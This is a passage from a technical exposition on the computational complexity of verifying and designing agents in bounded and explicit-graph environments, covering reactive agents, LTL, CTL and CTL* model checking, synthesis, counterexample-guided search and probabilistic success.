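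| 2 | 1 | P-complete | follow one run |
| 1 | any number | trivial | see whether the start state is a goal |

With two states, the only interesting case is that one is a goal and the other is the start state. Until the agent succeeds, the environment is always in the start state, so the agent learns nothing from the states it sees. It therefore needs a plan for only one unfinished run, which is a list of at most b actions. We can guess the list and check each action in turn using the next-state rule. If the goal is the only possible next state, the agent has succeeded. If the start state is possible, we go on to the next action. The list fails if it runs out before the agent succeeds or if an action has no next state.

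Adding a third state changes the complexity class, because each response can then carry one bit of information and the agent may need a different continuation for every sequence of bits. Adding more states does not change the class further.

The co-NP-complete row is the verification problem again. The two-state case with one action is easier because only one run can avoid the goal, and a polynomial-time algorithm can simulate that entire run.

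The table is the same for maintenance properties, provided that stopping early counts as failure. Stewart proves that the pattern also holds, with exponentially higher complexity, when runs can be exponentially long.

Design becomes easier if the agent needs only one successful run. The question is then whether some agent has a run that reaches the goal. The two "there exists" quantifiers merge, so we can guess only the run and check it against the next-state rule, because some agent picks exactly those actions. This optimistic version of design is NP-complete, like optimistic verification.

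Stewart concludes that limiting the number of states and actions will not make design tractable, and suggests restricting the next-state rule instead. The hardness results hold even when the rule must run in linear time, but removing the environment's uncertainty or its dependence on history helps.

### Simpler next-state rules

In a deterministic environment, an agent has only one run, so designing an agent means finding a sequence of at most b actions that reaches the goal. We can guess the sequence and simulate it, so the problem is in NP. Laurence and colleagues prove hardness with an environment where the agent sets the variables of a formula one after another and reaches the goal exactly when the formula is true. A successful agent exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the problem is NP-complete. Checking a given agent in the same environment takes polynomial time, so design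 is harder than checking unless P = NP.

In a history-independent environment, the next state depends only on the current state and action. We can then write out all the transitions in a table and work backwards from the goal. Let W₀ = G, and let Wᵢ₊₁ contain every state in Wᵢ together with every state e that has an action a for which

τ(e, a) ≠ ∅ and τ(e, a) ⊆ Wᵢ.

The set Wᵢ contains the states from which an agent can guarantee reaching the goal within i actions. The answer to the design problem is yes exactly when e₀ is in W_b. Each round computes the next set from the previous one in polynomial time, and the sets stop growing after at most |E| rounds, so the problem is in P.

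Deciding whether an agent can guarantee reaching a goal state is also P-complete, because the environment can represent a logic circuit made of "and" and "or" gates. Each gate is a state. At an "or" gate the agent picks which input to move to, and at an "and" gate the environment picks. The inputs with value 1 are the goal states. The agent can guarantee reaching one of them exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

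If the environment is deterministic as well, design is the problem of finding a route in a network of one-way streets, which is NL-complete.

The backward method also produces an agent that needs no memory. In each state that first appears in Wᵢ₊₁, the agent takes the action that put the state there. Every step leads to a set with a lower index, so the agent reaches the goal. Memory therefore gives no advantage for achievement properties in these environments. Randour reports that the same is true of almost all the classical single objectives for games on finite graphs, including games that never end.

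Without a bound on the length of runs, design in history-dependent environments is undecidable, since the version with one action is already undecidable. For achievement, however, a search can confirm every "yes". If some agent always reaches the goal, it does so within a fixed number of steps, because each step has only finitely many possible outcomes. Solving the bounded problem for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find the right bound. If no suitable agent exists, the search may go on forever. For maintenance, a similar search eventually confirms every "no", but no general method confirms every "yes".

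### Agents with limited memory

Guess-and-check works if we only accept agents with short descriptions. A reactive agent picks its action from the current state alone, so a table with |E| entries describes it. The design problem is then to decide whether there is a table for which every run of the agent has the property. The table and each run have polynomial length, and replaying a run takes polynomial time, so the problem is in Σ₂.

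Laurence and colleagues prove that it is also Σ₂-hard. They start from the problem of deciding whether ∃X ∀Y φ is true, where X is the variables x₁ to xₙ and Y is the variables y₁ to yₙ. Their environment is a version of the variable-setting game with the following moves.

| Current state | Available actions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | true, false | "yᵢ true", "yᵢ false" |
| "yᵢ true" or "yᵢ false", with i < n | next | xᵢ₊₁ |
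| "yₙ true" or "yₙ false" | eval | goal if φ is true, bad if it is false |

The run starts in x₁. The agent's action in state xᵢ sets the variable xᵢ, and the environment's response sets yᵢ.

The states "yᵢ true" and "yᵢ false" both lead to the same state xᵢ₊₁, so a reactive agent cannot tell which value yᵢ received when it sets xᵢ₊₁. Its table contains one fixed value for each xᵢ, and all its other moves are forced.

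Suppose some reactive agent always reaches the goal. Its table gives a value to every variable in X. The environment can produce every combination of values for Y, and each resulting run ends in the goal, so the table's values for X make φ true for every Y. Therefore ∃X ∀Y φ is true. Conversely, if ∃X ∀Y φ is true, we can take values for X that make φ true for every Y and write them into the table, and the resulting agent always reaches the goal. The same proof works for the maintenance property with B = {bad}.

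For agents with full memory, the same environments lead to the PSPACE-complete game described at the start of this section. In the small example, where ψ requires x₂ to equal y₁, an agent that remembers y₁ can copy it, but every reactive agent fails on at least one run. So restricting the search to reactive agents makes design easier, but it can miss the only agents that work.

Stewart's classification by states and actions also changes for reactive agents. With three states and two actions, there are only 2³ = 8 possible tables. If none of them works, one counterexample for each table proves it, so the problem is in co-NP. For agents with full memory and the same three states and two actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

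A k-reactive agent may use the last k states and the actions between them. For a fixed k, its table still has polynomial size, and Laurence and colleagues prove that design is still Σ₂-complete. To turn this problem into the reactive one, they treat each possible recent sequence as a single state. For the opposite translation, they stretch every state into a chain of k copies, so that whenever the agent has a real choice, the last k states all come from one original state. If k can be as large as the bound on the run, a k-reactive agent can use the whole history of the run, and the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

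An oblivious agent ignores the states and follows a fixed list of actions. Design is Σ₂-complete for these agents too, and the same environment can be used in the proof because the agent sets xᵢ at a known step and its other moves are forced. Laurence and colleagues call oblivious agents "0-reactive", but these agents know how many steps have passed, so they are not simply weaker than reactive agents. In a deterministic environment, an oblivious agent can do everything an agent with full memory can, because there is only one run to plan for. A reactive agent may fail there if it has to take different actions on two visits to the same state.

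For deterministic environments, design is NP-complete for all three kinds of agent. So limiting memory lowers the complexity class only when the environment is uncertain.

Laurence and colleagues also state a result in which hiding the state from the agent appears to make design harder. The environment is history-independent, there is no limit on the number of actions, and the agent must reach one state while avoiding another. If the agent can see the current state, the backward method solves this in polynomial time once we remove the state to avoid. The problem is PSPACE-hard for oblivious agents, which cannot see the state. Their designer has to track the set of states the environment might be in, and there are up to 2^|E| such sets, so the shortest working list of actions can be exponentially long.

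### When checking is harder than designing

Design is at least as hard as verification over the class of all bounded environments, because we can turn a verification problem into a design problem by building the given agent into the environment. The new environment has a single action. At each step, its next-state rule runs the agent's program to compute the agent's action, then applies the old rule to that action. The new rule needs somewhat more time per step and has to treat an early stop as a failure. A suitable agent for the new environment exists exactly when the original agent is correct.

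This argument replaces the original environment with a more complicated one. If we keep the original environment, checking can be harder than design. In the bit-revealing environment, an agent that always accepts solves the design problem for every n. But checking an agent that contains a hidden formula requires deciding whether the formula is a tautology, so verification is co-NP-complete for this family of environments.

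Checking an agent is harder than designing one in every history-independent environment with enough uncertainty, not only when the design question is trivial. We can make the bit-revealing environment history-independent by including the number of bits revealed so far in the state, which takes about 2n states. Checking an arbitrary agent program there is still co-NP-complete, while the backward method solves the design problem for every history-independent environment in polynomial time. The comparison below is for achievement properties, and the agent to be checked is always given as a program.

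| Environment | Checking a given agent | Designing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| history-dependent, uncertain | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| history-dependent, deterministic | P-complete | NP-complete |
| history-independent, uncertain | co-NP-complete | P-complete |
| history-independent, deterministic | P-complete | NL-complete |

In the deterministic history-independent case, checking is P-complete because the agent's program may evaluate a large circuit before it chooses an action. Designing an agent only requires finding a route, and the designer never has to analyse such a program.

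Checking an agent can be harder than designing one because a designer can choose an agent whose correctness is easy to see, while a checker must work with the agent it is given. When the environment is simple, all the difficulty may lie in the agent. This suggests that, given the choice, it can be better to build an agent together with the evidence for its correctness than to check it afterwards.

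### The opposite gap in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite runs, with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". Aminof and colleagues give the example of a rule that whenever a robot is in Room 1 and moves, it will next be in Room 1 or Room 4. In the standard design problem for LTL, usually called synthesis, the environment and the agent take turns setting Boolean variables forever, and the agent must make a given formula true whatever the environment does.

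Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* that checking a given finite-state agent against an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, while synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. Aminof and colleagues credit the synthesis result to Pnueli and Rosner (1989). The class 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, which means 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial. Synthesis is provably harder than checking, because PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME and the hierarchy theorems show that EXPTIME is smaller than 2EXPTIME. No such separation has been proved between co-NP and PSPACE.

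Both problems can be solved with an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and tests whether it satisfies the formula. To check an agent, we look for a run that violates the formula, and the automaton may guess what will happen later in that run. Such an automaton needs only exponentially many states, which we can generate as we go, in polynomial memory. In synthesis, the automaton cannot guess in the same way, because the agent must choose its next action without knowing what the environment will do. The usual method therefore builds a deterministic automaton, which can have doubly exponentially many states.

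Aminof and colleagues then treat this automaton as a game. If it has N states and uses d different priorities (numbers that determine which infinite runs succeed), solving the game takes time of about N raised to a multiple of d. The number of priorities can be exponential, but this does not add a third exponential to the running time, because the exponents multiply. For example, if N is 2 to the power 2ⁿ and d is 2ⁿ, then N to the power d is 2 to the power 2²ⁿ.

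Part of the gap arises because verification takes both the agent and the formula as input, while synthesis takes only the formula. The smallest agent that satisfies a formula can be doubly exponentially longer than the formula, so the complexity of checking such an agent would also be doubly exponential if we measured it by the formula's length alone.

Bansal and colleagues found that the format a designer chooses for an agent can make it exponentially harder to check. They studied LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. LTLf synthesis tools can produce a terminating agent, which stops when it has satisfied the formula, or a non-terminating agent, which runs forever and succeeds if the formula was true of the run up to some point. Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both, but checking is PSPACE-complete for terminating agents and EXPSPACE-complete for non-terminating ones.

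The difference lies in the counterexamples. A terminating agent is faulty if one of its finite runs violates the formula, whereas a non-terminating agent is faulty if it has an infinite run whose every finite prefix violates the formula. An automaton that recognises such infinite runs can need doubly exponentially many states, even if it is nondeterministic. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that synthesis tools produce terminating agents, although most of the tools they surveyed did not.

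Some shortcuts work for design but give wrong answers in checking. Suppose an agent must achieve a goal γ, but only in environments guaranteed to satisfy an assumption ε. A common method is to design an agent for the formula "if ε, then γ" instead. Aminof and colleagues prove that an agent for the original task exists exactly when an agent for this formula exists. One direction is immediate, because any agent that guarantees the formula also achieves γ in those environments. The other direction holds because either the agent or the environment must have a winning strategy in such games. If no agent can guarantee the formula, then some environment strategy guarantees that ε is true and γ is false. This environment satisfies the assumption and defeats every agent, so no agent can do the original task.

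But a particular agent can be correct for the original task and still violate the formula. In Aminof and colleagues' example, the environment first makes a variable f true or false, and the agent then picks action a or b. The assumption ε is "if f, then a", and the goal γ is "if f, then b". An environment can guarantee ε only by making f false, since otherwise the agent could pick b. γ is then true whichever action the agent picks, so every agent is correct. But an agent that picks a violates "if ε, then γ" in an environment that makes f true, so a checker that tested agents against this formula would reject a correct agent.

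### Designing by repeated checking

If checking is fast enough in practice, we can use it to search for an agent. The simplest method is to check candidates one by one until one passes. In a better method, called counterexample-guided synthesis, the checker returns a counterexample whenever a candidate fails, and the search skips all later candidates that would fail on it too.

A counterexample for a reactive agent rules out every table with the same actions in the states that the failing run visits, because all of those tables have the same failing run. If the run visits only 3 of 20 states and there are two actions, one counterexample rules out 2¹⁷ tables, or about 131,000.

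Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured how many checks this saves in a small program-repair task. Each program reads 4 or 8 bits and combines them in a binary tree, with an operator (AND, OR or XOR) at each node. Every operator starts as AND, and the repair procedure has to change the operators until the program gives the right output on every input. The procedure gets information about the target outputs only by submitting programs to a checker, which either accepts a program or returns the first input on which it is wrong, along with the correct output. The search was an explicit procedure and used no neural model.

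With 8 bits there are seven nodes, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 programs, and each served as a target. Lu also tested a version in which the procedure could change only the nodes directly above the input bits. The results are averages over all targets and 16 orderings of the candidates.

| Input bits | Nodes open to change | Possible targets | Mean checks, blind search | Mean checks, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
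| 4 | 2 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | all 3 | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | 4 | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | all 7 | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

Blind search checks half the candidates on average. Guided search averages slightly fewer checks than the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 11.1 for 2,187 candidates. This is roughly as expected if each counterexample excludes about half of the remaining programs. In the largest case, guided search never needed more than 35 checks.

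The saving in total work is much smaller than the saving in full checks. The guided search still goes through the candidates in the same order and tests each one against the stored counterexamples, which takes time that the table does not include. Lu warns against reading the figures as a proportional saving in computation. Guided search is most useful when a full check takes far more computation than a test on a few stored examples. That is likely when a full check covers exponentially many runs, but in Lu's task it covers at most 256 inputs.

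The method also does not improve the worst case. Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment has to set n variables, and only one combination reaches the goal. Each failing run excludes only the combination the agent tried, so the search may need 2ⁿ checks.

Counterexamples also cannot help if no candidate is correct. Lu proves this for a target that outputs 1 when the first half of the bits are all 1 or the second half are all 1, if the procedure may change every operator except the AND at the top of the tree. When the first half of the bits are 1 and the rest are 0, the target outputs 1. But AND, OR and XOR all give 0 when both inputs are 0, so the second half of the tree gives 0, and so does the AND at the top. Every permitted program is therefore wrong on this input. If the procedure may also change the top operator to OR, a permitted program can compute the target.

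## How the property changes the difficulty

Achievement and maintenance properties depend only on which states a run visits. Many requirements also concern the order of events or what could still happen later, and expressing these requires a richer language. A richer language doesn't always make checking harder. Conditions on single runs are harder to check than conditions on how runs branch if the agent and environment form an explicit graph, but easier in bounded history-dependent environments.

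### Six kinds of requirement

*On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) uses the example of a household robot that fetches beer from the refrigerator and opens the front door. The doorbell can ring at any time. The table gives one requirement for such a robot in each language.

| Language | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | The robot fetches a beer. | F beer |
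| Maintenance | The robot never leaves the house. | G ¬outside |
| Boolean combination | If the bell ever rings, the robot opens the door at some time. | F bell → F open |
| LTL | Whenever the bell rings, the robot opens the door afterwards. | G (bell → F open) |
| CTL | The robot can always still get back to its charger. | AG EF charger |
| CTL* | The robot eventually keeps off the stairs for good, and can always still get back to its charger. | A FG ¬stairs ∧ AG EF charger |

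F means "now or at some later point", G means "now and at every later point", and X means "at the next point". The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ holds now or at some later point and φ holds at every point before that. LTL combines these operators freely with "and", "or" and "not", and an agent has the property if the formula is true at the start of every run. A robot that opens the door at noon and ignores the bell in the evening satisfies the Boolean combination in the table, but not the LTL formula.

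Computation tree logic (CTL) adds A ("on every run from here") and E ("on at least one run from here"). In CTL, each temporal operator must directly follow an A or an E. CTL* drops this restriction, so it contains both LTL and CTL.

The agent is deterministic, so A and E range over the environment's choices. AG EF charger means that the environment could always respond in a way that brings the robot back to the charger. It does not mean that the robot can force its return, which is the kind of property that logics of strategic ability express.

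LTL cannot express AG EF charger, the property that the robot can always still reach its charger. Suppose the robot can either stay in the hall or go to its charger and remain there. AG EF charger then holds. If we lock the charging room, the only run left is the one where the robot stays in the hall forever. That run was already possible, so every LTL property that held before still holds, but AG EF charger does not.

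LTL can also express properties that CTL cannot. Suppose the robot may stay in the hall for ever, or climb the stairs once and remain on the upper floor. Every run eventually stays off the stairs for good, so FG ¬stairs is true. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG ¬stairs, is false, because a robot that stays in the hall could still climb the stairs at any time. *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026) uses this pair of formulas to separate the two languages, since no CTL formula is equivalent to FG ¬stairs and no LTL formula is equivalent to AF AG ¬stairs.

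### Goals, bad states and their combinations on a graph

If the environment is history-independent, the agent has finite memory, and both have explicit descriptions, we can combine them into one graph with a node for each pair of environment state and memory state, and an edge for each possible next step. Runs may now be infinite. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, treats a run that stops as repeating its last state for ever, so every node has at least one outgoing edge.

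An agent violates a maintenance property if the graph has a route from the start to a bad node. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess this route one node at a time, storing only the current node and the next. An agent violates an achievement property if the graph has a route from the start to a cycle, with no goal node on either. The algorithm then also has to store one node of the cycle, to check that the route returns to it. Both searches need only logarithmic memory, so detecting a violation is in NL. Since NL is closed under complement, verifying that there is no violation is also in NL. Both verification problems are NL-complete because deciding whether a route exists is already NL-complete.

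Combining such properties with "and" adds little difficulty. Every run satisfies "φ and ψ" exactly when every run satisfies φ and every run satisfies ψ, so we can check the two properties separately. Separate checks are not enough for "or", because every run can satisfy "φ or ψ" even when some runs satisfy only φ and others only ψ.

Verification is co-NP-hard when the property requires each run to avoid at least one of k sets of nodes. To show this, a logical formula made of k clauses, each a list of alternatives such as "x₁ or not x₃", can be encoded as a graph. The graph has one fork per variable, where the run passes through either a node for "true" or a node for "false" before the branches rejoin. The j-th set contains the nodes that make the j-th clause true. A run visits all k sets exactly when its values satisfy all the clauses, so every run avoids at least one set exactly when the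 formula is unsatisfiable, which is co-NP-hard to decide.

Verification is also in co-NP for any Boolean combination of achievement and maintenance properties. Whether a run violates the combination depends only on which of the properties' sets of states it visits. We can therefore shorten a failing run by cutting out any detour that visits no new set, which leaves a path of polynomial length followed by a loop. So allowing "or" is enough to take the problem from NL to co-NP, even though the graph lists every state.

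### Checking CTL by labelling nodes

The standard algorithm for CTL starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards, labelling each node with the parts that are true there. For AG EF charger, it first marks the charger nodes. It then works backwards along the edges to mark every node that can reach a charger, which are the nodes where EF charger is true. Finally, it works backwards from the unmarked nodes. Any node that can reach one of them violates AG EF charger.

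The other operators are similar. EX φ is true at a node if φ is true at some successor. For E(φ U ψ), the algorithm starts at the nodes where ψ is true and works backwards through nodes where φ is true. For EG φ, it keeps only the nodes where φ is true and repeatedly deletes any that have no successor left. Formulas with A can be rewritten using E and negation. For example, AF φ means the same as ¬EG ¬φ. Each operator takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so the total time is proportional to the graph's size times the formula's length. With ten million edges and ten operators, this is on the order of 100 million steps.

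CTL checking is also P-hard, because the graph can represent a logic circuit, as in the design problem for history-independent environments. If the circuit's layers alternate between "or" gates and "and" gates, the formula EX AX EX AX … one, with an operator for each layer, is true at the output gate exactly when the circuit outputs 1. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (2011) proves that the problem is P-complete if we allow at least one temporal operator, whichever it is. The problem becomes easier to split among many processors if formulas contain no negation and use only EX and EF.

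Checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time even when "there exists" and "for all" alternate many times in it, because the truth of each part depends only on the current node and not on how the run got there. One bit per node is therefore enough to record whether that part is true.

### Checking LTL with an automaton

Vardi's method uses a Büchi automaton to search for a run that violates an LTL formula. The automaton accepts an infinite run if some sequence of nondeterministic choices takes it through an accepting state infinitely often.

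Suppose the robot must return to its charger again and again, written GF charger. A run violates this if, from some point on, the robot is never at the charger. Vardi gives a two-state automaton for violations of this form. In the first state, it can read any node. At some point it guesses that the robot has left the charger for the last time and moves to the second, accepting state, where it can read only nodes away from the charger.

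We then pair every node of the graph with each state of the automaton, and join two pairs by an edge if the graph and the automaton can both take that step. The robot can violate the requirement exactly when some reachable cycle in the new graph contains an accepting state. We check for such a cycle by searching for a route and a loop, as for achievement properties.

For a longer formula, the automaton keeps a list of obligations, which are parts of the formula that must be true from here on. It splits each one into a condition on the present and an obligation for the next point. For example, φ U ψ is true now exactly when either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next point. The automaton guesses which case applies. A second list records the "until" obligations still outstanding, and the automaton accepts only if this list becomes empty infinitely often, so ψ cannot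 be postponed forever. If the formula has m parts, each list has at most 2ᵐ possible contents, so the automaton has at most 4ᵐ states.

The running time is therefore linear in the size of the graph and exponential in the length of the formula. For a graph with a million nodes, there are at most about 10⁹ pairs if the formula has 5 parts, and about 10¹⁸ if it has 20. Vardi considers such a bound reasonable because specifications are usually short. The graph is often huge, but doubling its size only doubles the running time. For any fixed formula, the problem is in NL.

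The algorithm can generate the pairs as it needs them, so LTL checking is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, even for a graph with two nodes, 0 and 1, and edges from each node to both. The runs of this graph are all the infinite sequences of bits. Given a program with polynomial memory, we can write an LTL formula that is true exactly when the sequence does not record an accepting computation of the program. The formula has to compare each memory cell with its contents one step later, which takes a polynomial number of X operators. All runs satisfy the formula exactly when the program does not accept.

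This proof needs a graph with two different cycles whose nodes can all reach one another. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner show in *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL* that LTL checking is PSPACE-hard only on graphs with such cycles. Without them, a run passes through its loops in a fixed order and can never return to an earlier one. An LTL formula φ cannot distinguish numbers of repetitions beyond about |φ| + 1, so if a failing run exists, there is one with a description of polynomial length. The problem is then in co-NP, and it remains co-NP-hard even on graphs whose only cycles are at the final nodes.

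To check CTL*, we can label nodes as in CTL and run the LTL algorithm for each A or E. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like LTL. CTL+ lies between CTL and CTL*, and allows Boolean combinations such as E(F a ∧ F b ∧ F c) after a single A or E. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen prove in *Model checking CTL+ and FCTL is hard* that checking CTL+ is complete for Δ₂, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to an NP solver. The upper bound is expected from the co-NP result for Boolean combinations, since each A or E needs a hard search whose answer may affect the next.

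### Conditions on single runs in bounded environments

In a bounded history-dependent environment, we can no longer write out a small graph of agent and environment, because the next step may depend on the entire run so far. But every run is short, and Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012) explain in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* that checking a run against an LTL formula takes polynomial time. We start at the end of the run and work backwards, computing the truth of each part of the formula from its value one point later. Here is the calculation for the doorbell requirement on a run with five points.

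| Point | Event | F open | bell → F open | G (bell → F open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | false | true | true |
| 3 | bell | false | false | false |
| 2 | open | true | true | false |
| 1 | bell | true | true | false |
| 0 | none | true | true | false |

The formula is false at point 0 because nobody answered the second ring. Each entry takes constant work, so the total work is proportional to the length of the run times the length of the formula.

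Some formulas change meaning when runs are finite. GF charger and FG charger both mean that the robot is at its charger at the last point. X also has two versions, because "at the next point" can count as either true or false when there is no next point. Neither change affects the running time.

Each run has at most b actions, so a failing run is still a short counterexample and verification for LTL stays in co-NP. It is co-NP-complete because achievement properties are a special case. The PSPACE-hardness proof fails here because a program with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, too many to encode in b actions.

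### When recovery must remain possible

Suppose that after every fault, the agent must still have some chance of recovering. In CTL this is AG (fault → EF safe). *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (2021) studies a version in which recovery must be possible within k steps. Written out with quantifiers over runs, the requirement is

∀r (r ends in a fault → ∃r′ such that r′ continues r and reaches a safe state),

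where r and r′ are runs of the agent that need not be complete. Both have polynomial length and we can replay both in polynomial time, so the verification problem is in Π₂.

Verifying this property is also Π₂-hard, by a reduction from deciding whether a statement ∀X ∃Y ψ is true, where X and Y are groups of variables. The environment reveals values for X, enters the state "fault", and then reveals values for Y. It then moves to "safe" if ψ is true and to "bad" otherwise. The agent always picks "next". There is one fault for every combination of values for X, and recovery from it is possible exactly when some values for Y make ψ true. The agent therefore has the property exactly when ∀X ∃Y ψ is true.

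For example, let X and Y be one bit each and let ψ require them to be equal. Two of the four runs end in "bad", so the agent does not always recover. But recovery is possible after each fault, because the second bit could still match the first.

The words "after every fault" are essential. The simpler formula AG EF safe also applies to the last point of each run, when nothing more can happen, so in a bounded environment it is true exactly when every complete run ends in a safe state. That is a condition on single runs, and checking it is in co-NP. The original problem is also in co-NP if recovery must come within a fixed number k of steps, because there are then at most |E|ᵏ continuations to try.

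As with the delivery agent, one run is not enough to prove that an agent violates AG (fault → EF safe), because the proof must also show that no continuation after the fault reaches a safe state. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) addresses the practical problem of deciding which part of the branching structure to show a user as evidence.

Each further alternation between A and E raises the problem by at most one level in the polynomial hierarchy. If we first move all negations inwards, checking a formula that begins with A and has k alternating blocks of A and E is in Πₖ, because each block ranges over continuations of polynomial length.

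If the nesting can grow with the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete. For the lower bound, the environment reveals bits x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, then moves to "goal" if ψ is true. The agent again only picks "next". The CTL formula EX AX EX AX … EX goal is true at the start exactly when

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … ψ

is true, and deciding this is PSPACE-complete. In the design problem, this game was between an agent and its environment. Here the agent has no choices to make, and both players' moves come from the property. For the upper bound, we can evaluate any CTL* formula recursively by trying all continuations one at a time. The recursion is only as deep as the formula, and each level stores one run, so polynomial memory is enough.

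| Property | Explicit graph, endless runs | Bounded, history-dependent environment |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement or maintenance | NL-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Boolean combination | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | co-NP-complete |
| CTL | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

As the two columns show, LTL is harder to verify than CTL on graphs but easier in bounded, history-dependent environments. LTL is hard on graphs because runs can be very long, and bounding their length removes that difficulty. CTL is easy there because one label per node is enough, but in a history-dependent environment we would need a label for every possible history.

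In a deterministic environment there is only one run, so A and E mean the same thing. Every CTL* formula then reduces to an LTL formula, which we can check in polynomial time.

### Alternation and its cost

In bounded environments, the difficulty depends mainly on how often "for all runs" and "there exists a run" alternate in the property. Research on properties that compare several runs has found the same pattern. One such property is that a system's visible output must not reveal secret input. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a conference website that broke this rule. It listed two papers as pending, but the "session" column read "not yet assigned" for one and was blank for the other. An author could compare these entries with those of papers whose results were already out and tell which of the two had been accepted.

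For a deterministic system, this kind of secrecy is a condition on all pairs of runs, with no quantifier alternation. For a nondeterministic system, it has the form "for all pairs of runs there exists a third". Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner show that, on explicit graphs without cycles and with the formula fixed, this one alternation raises the problem from NL-complete to co-NP-complete. Each further alternation raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The increase is much larger on graphs with cycles, where each alternation adds a further exponential, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025).

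The difficulty also depends on the size of the objects a formula quantifies over. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) allows formulas to quantify over sets of runs, which can be exponentially large. Even on graphs without cycles, each quantifier alternation moves the problem up one level in an exponential-time version of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies within EXPSPACE.

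Planning under disruption also follows this pattern. Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, consider a researcher who has to reach a conference in time despite cancelled flights and programme changes. With one disruption, there must be an initial plan such that, whatever the disruption, some new plan still works, which has the form of a Σ₃ question. Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that, for n disruptions and a limited time, the problem is Σ₂ₙ₊₁-complete in a class of systems where only a limited number of things can happen in each time step. The problem is closer to design than to verification, because the first quantifier requires finding a plan.

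### Are hard formulas rare in practice?

The requirements engineers write may not resemble the formulas in these proofs. They usually have a handful of operators, and their automata are often much smaller than the worst case. *ATL\*AS* (2025), which presents a tool for checking systems of several agents, provides recent evidence for this. In its experiments, the automata for finite runs were often far below their worst-case size, and checking was often several orders of magnitude faster than with infinite runs. The automata for infinite runs could stay large even when an optimised tool produced them.

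On explicit graphs, I think the objection is largely right, since the exponential part of the cost depends only on the formula.

It is hard to turn "practical formulas" into a restriction that guarantees easy checking. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) shows that deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete even with a single atomic proposition, and Kuhtz and Finkbeiner build their hardness proof for graphs on this result. *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations* (2015) shows that limiting how deeply temporal operators nest does not make LTL checking tractable in general. Restricting the Boolean operators helps in some cases. In *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (2008), Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues classified almost all combinations of Boolean and temporal operators. For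 each combination they classified, checking is either tractable, and in NL, or NP-hard.

In bounded history-dependent environments, the objection fails because the formulas in the hardness proofs are already short. Checking F goal, which has one operator, is co-NP-complete, and checking AG (fault → EF safe), which has two temporal operators, is Π₂-complete. The difficulty comes from the programs for the agent and the environment, so only restricting those programs or the environment's uncertainty can make these checks easier.

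## Success with a given probability

So far, a single failing run, however unlikely, has been enough to show that an agent lacks a property. If the environment's choices are random, we can instead require the agent to succeed with probability at least p. On explicit graphs, this weaker requirement is about as hard to check. But if the agent is a program in a bounded environment, checking that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time is probably harder than checking that it always succeeds.

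### Chance and adversaries

The model changes only in its next-state rule, which now gives each possible next state a probability, written as a fraction. These probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and an agent's success probability is the total probability of all complete runs that have the property. In the bit-revealing environment with three fair bits, the agent that accepts when at least one bit is 1 succeeds with probability 7/8.

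Suppose an agent calls heads or tails before the environment shows one side of a coin. If the environment tosses a fair coin, the agent is right half the time whatever it calls, but an adversarial environment that knows the call can make the agent wrong every time. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) contrasts an "indifferent" player that flips coins with a "purposeful" one, called a scheduler.

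Many environments contain both random events and behaviour that has no assigned probabilities. For example, a delivery robot's wheels slip at random, while the people in the building may do anything. The robot has no definite success probability until we specify how those people behave, so the natural requirement is that it succeed with probability at least p under every scheduler, that is, however they behave.

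In a bounded environment without a scheduler, success with probability 1 means success on every run, because there are finitely many runs and each has positive probability. If runs can be endless, an agent can succeed with probability 1 and still fail on some run. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a door that opens with probability 1/2 on each push. The robot lacks the achievement property because there is a run on which the door never opens, but that run has probability 0, so the robot gets through with probability 1.

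### Equations for an explicit graph

A reactive agent always takes the same action in a given state, so once we fix the agent, each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. The result is a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on every edge. Here is one for a robot that has to deliver a parcel to an office.

| Current state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| hall | lift (1/2), stairs (1/2) |
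| lift | office (1/2), hall (1/2) |
| stairs | hall (3/4), fallen (1/4) |

The office is the goal, and a robot that has fallen stays where it is. Let h, l and s be the probabilities of reaching the office from the hall, the lift and the stairs. Each is the weighted average of the values one step later:

h = ½l + ½s

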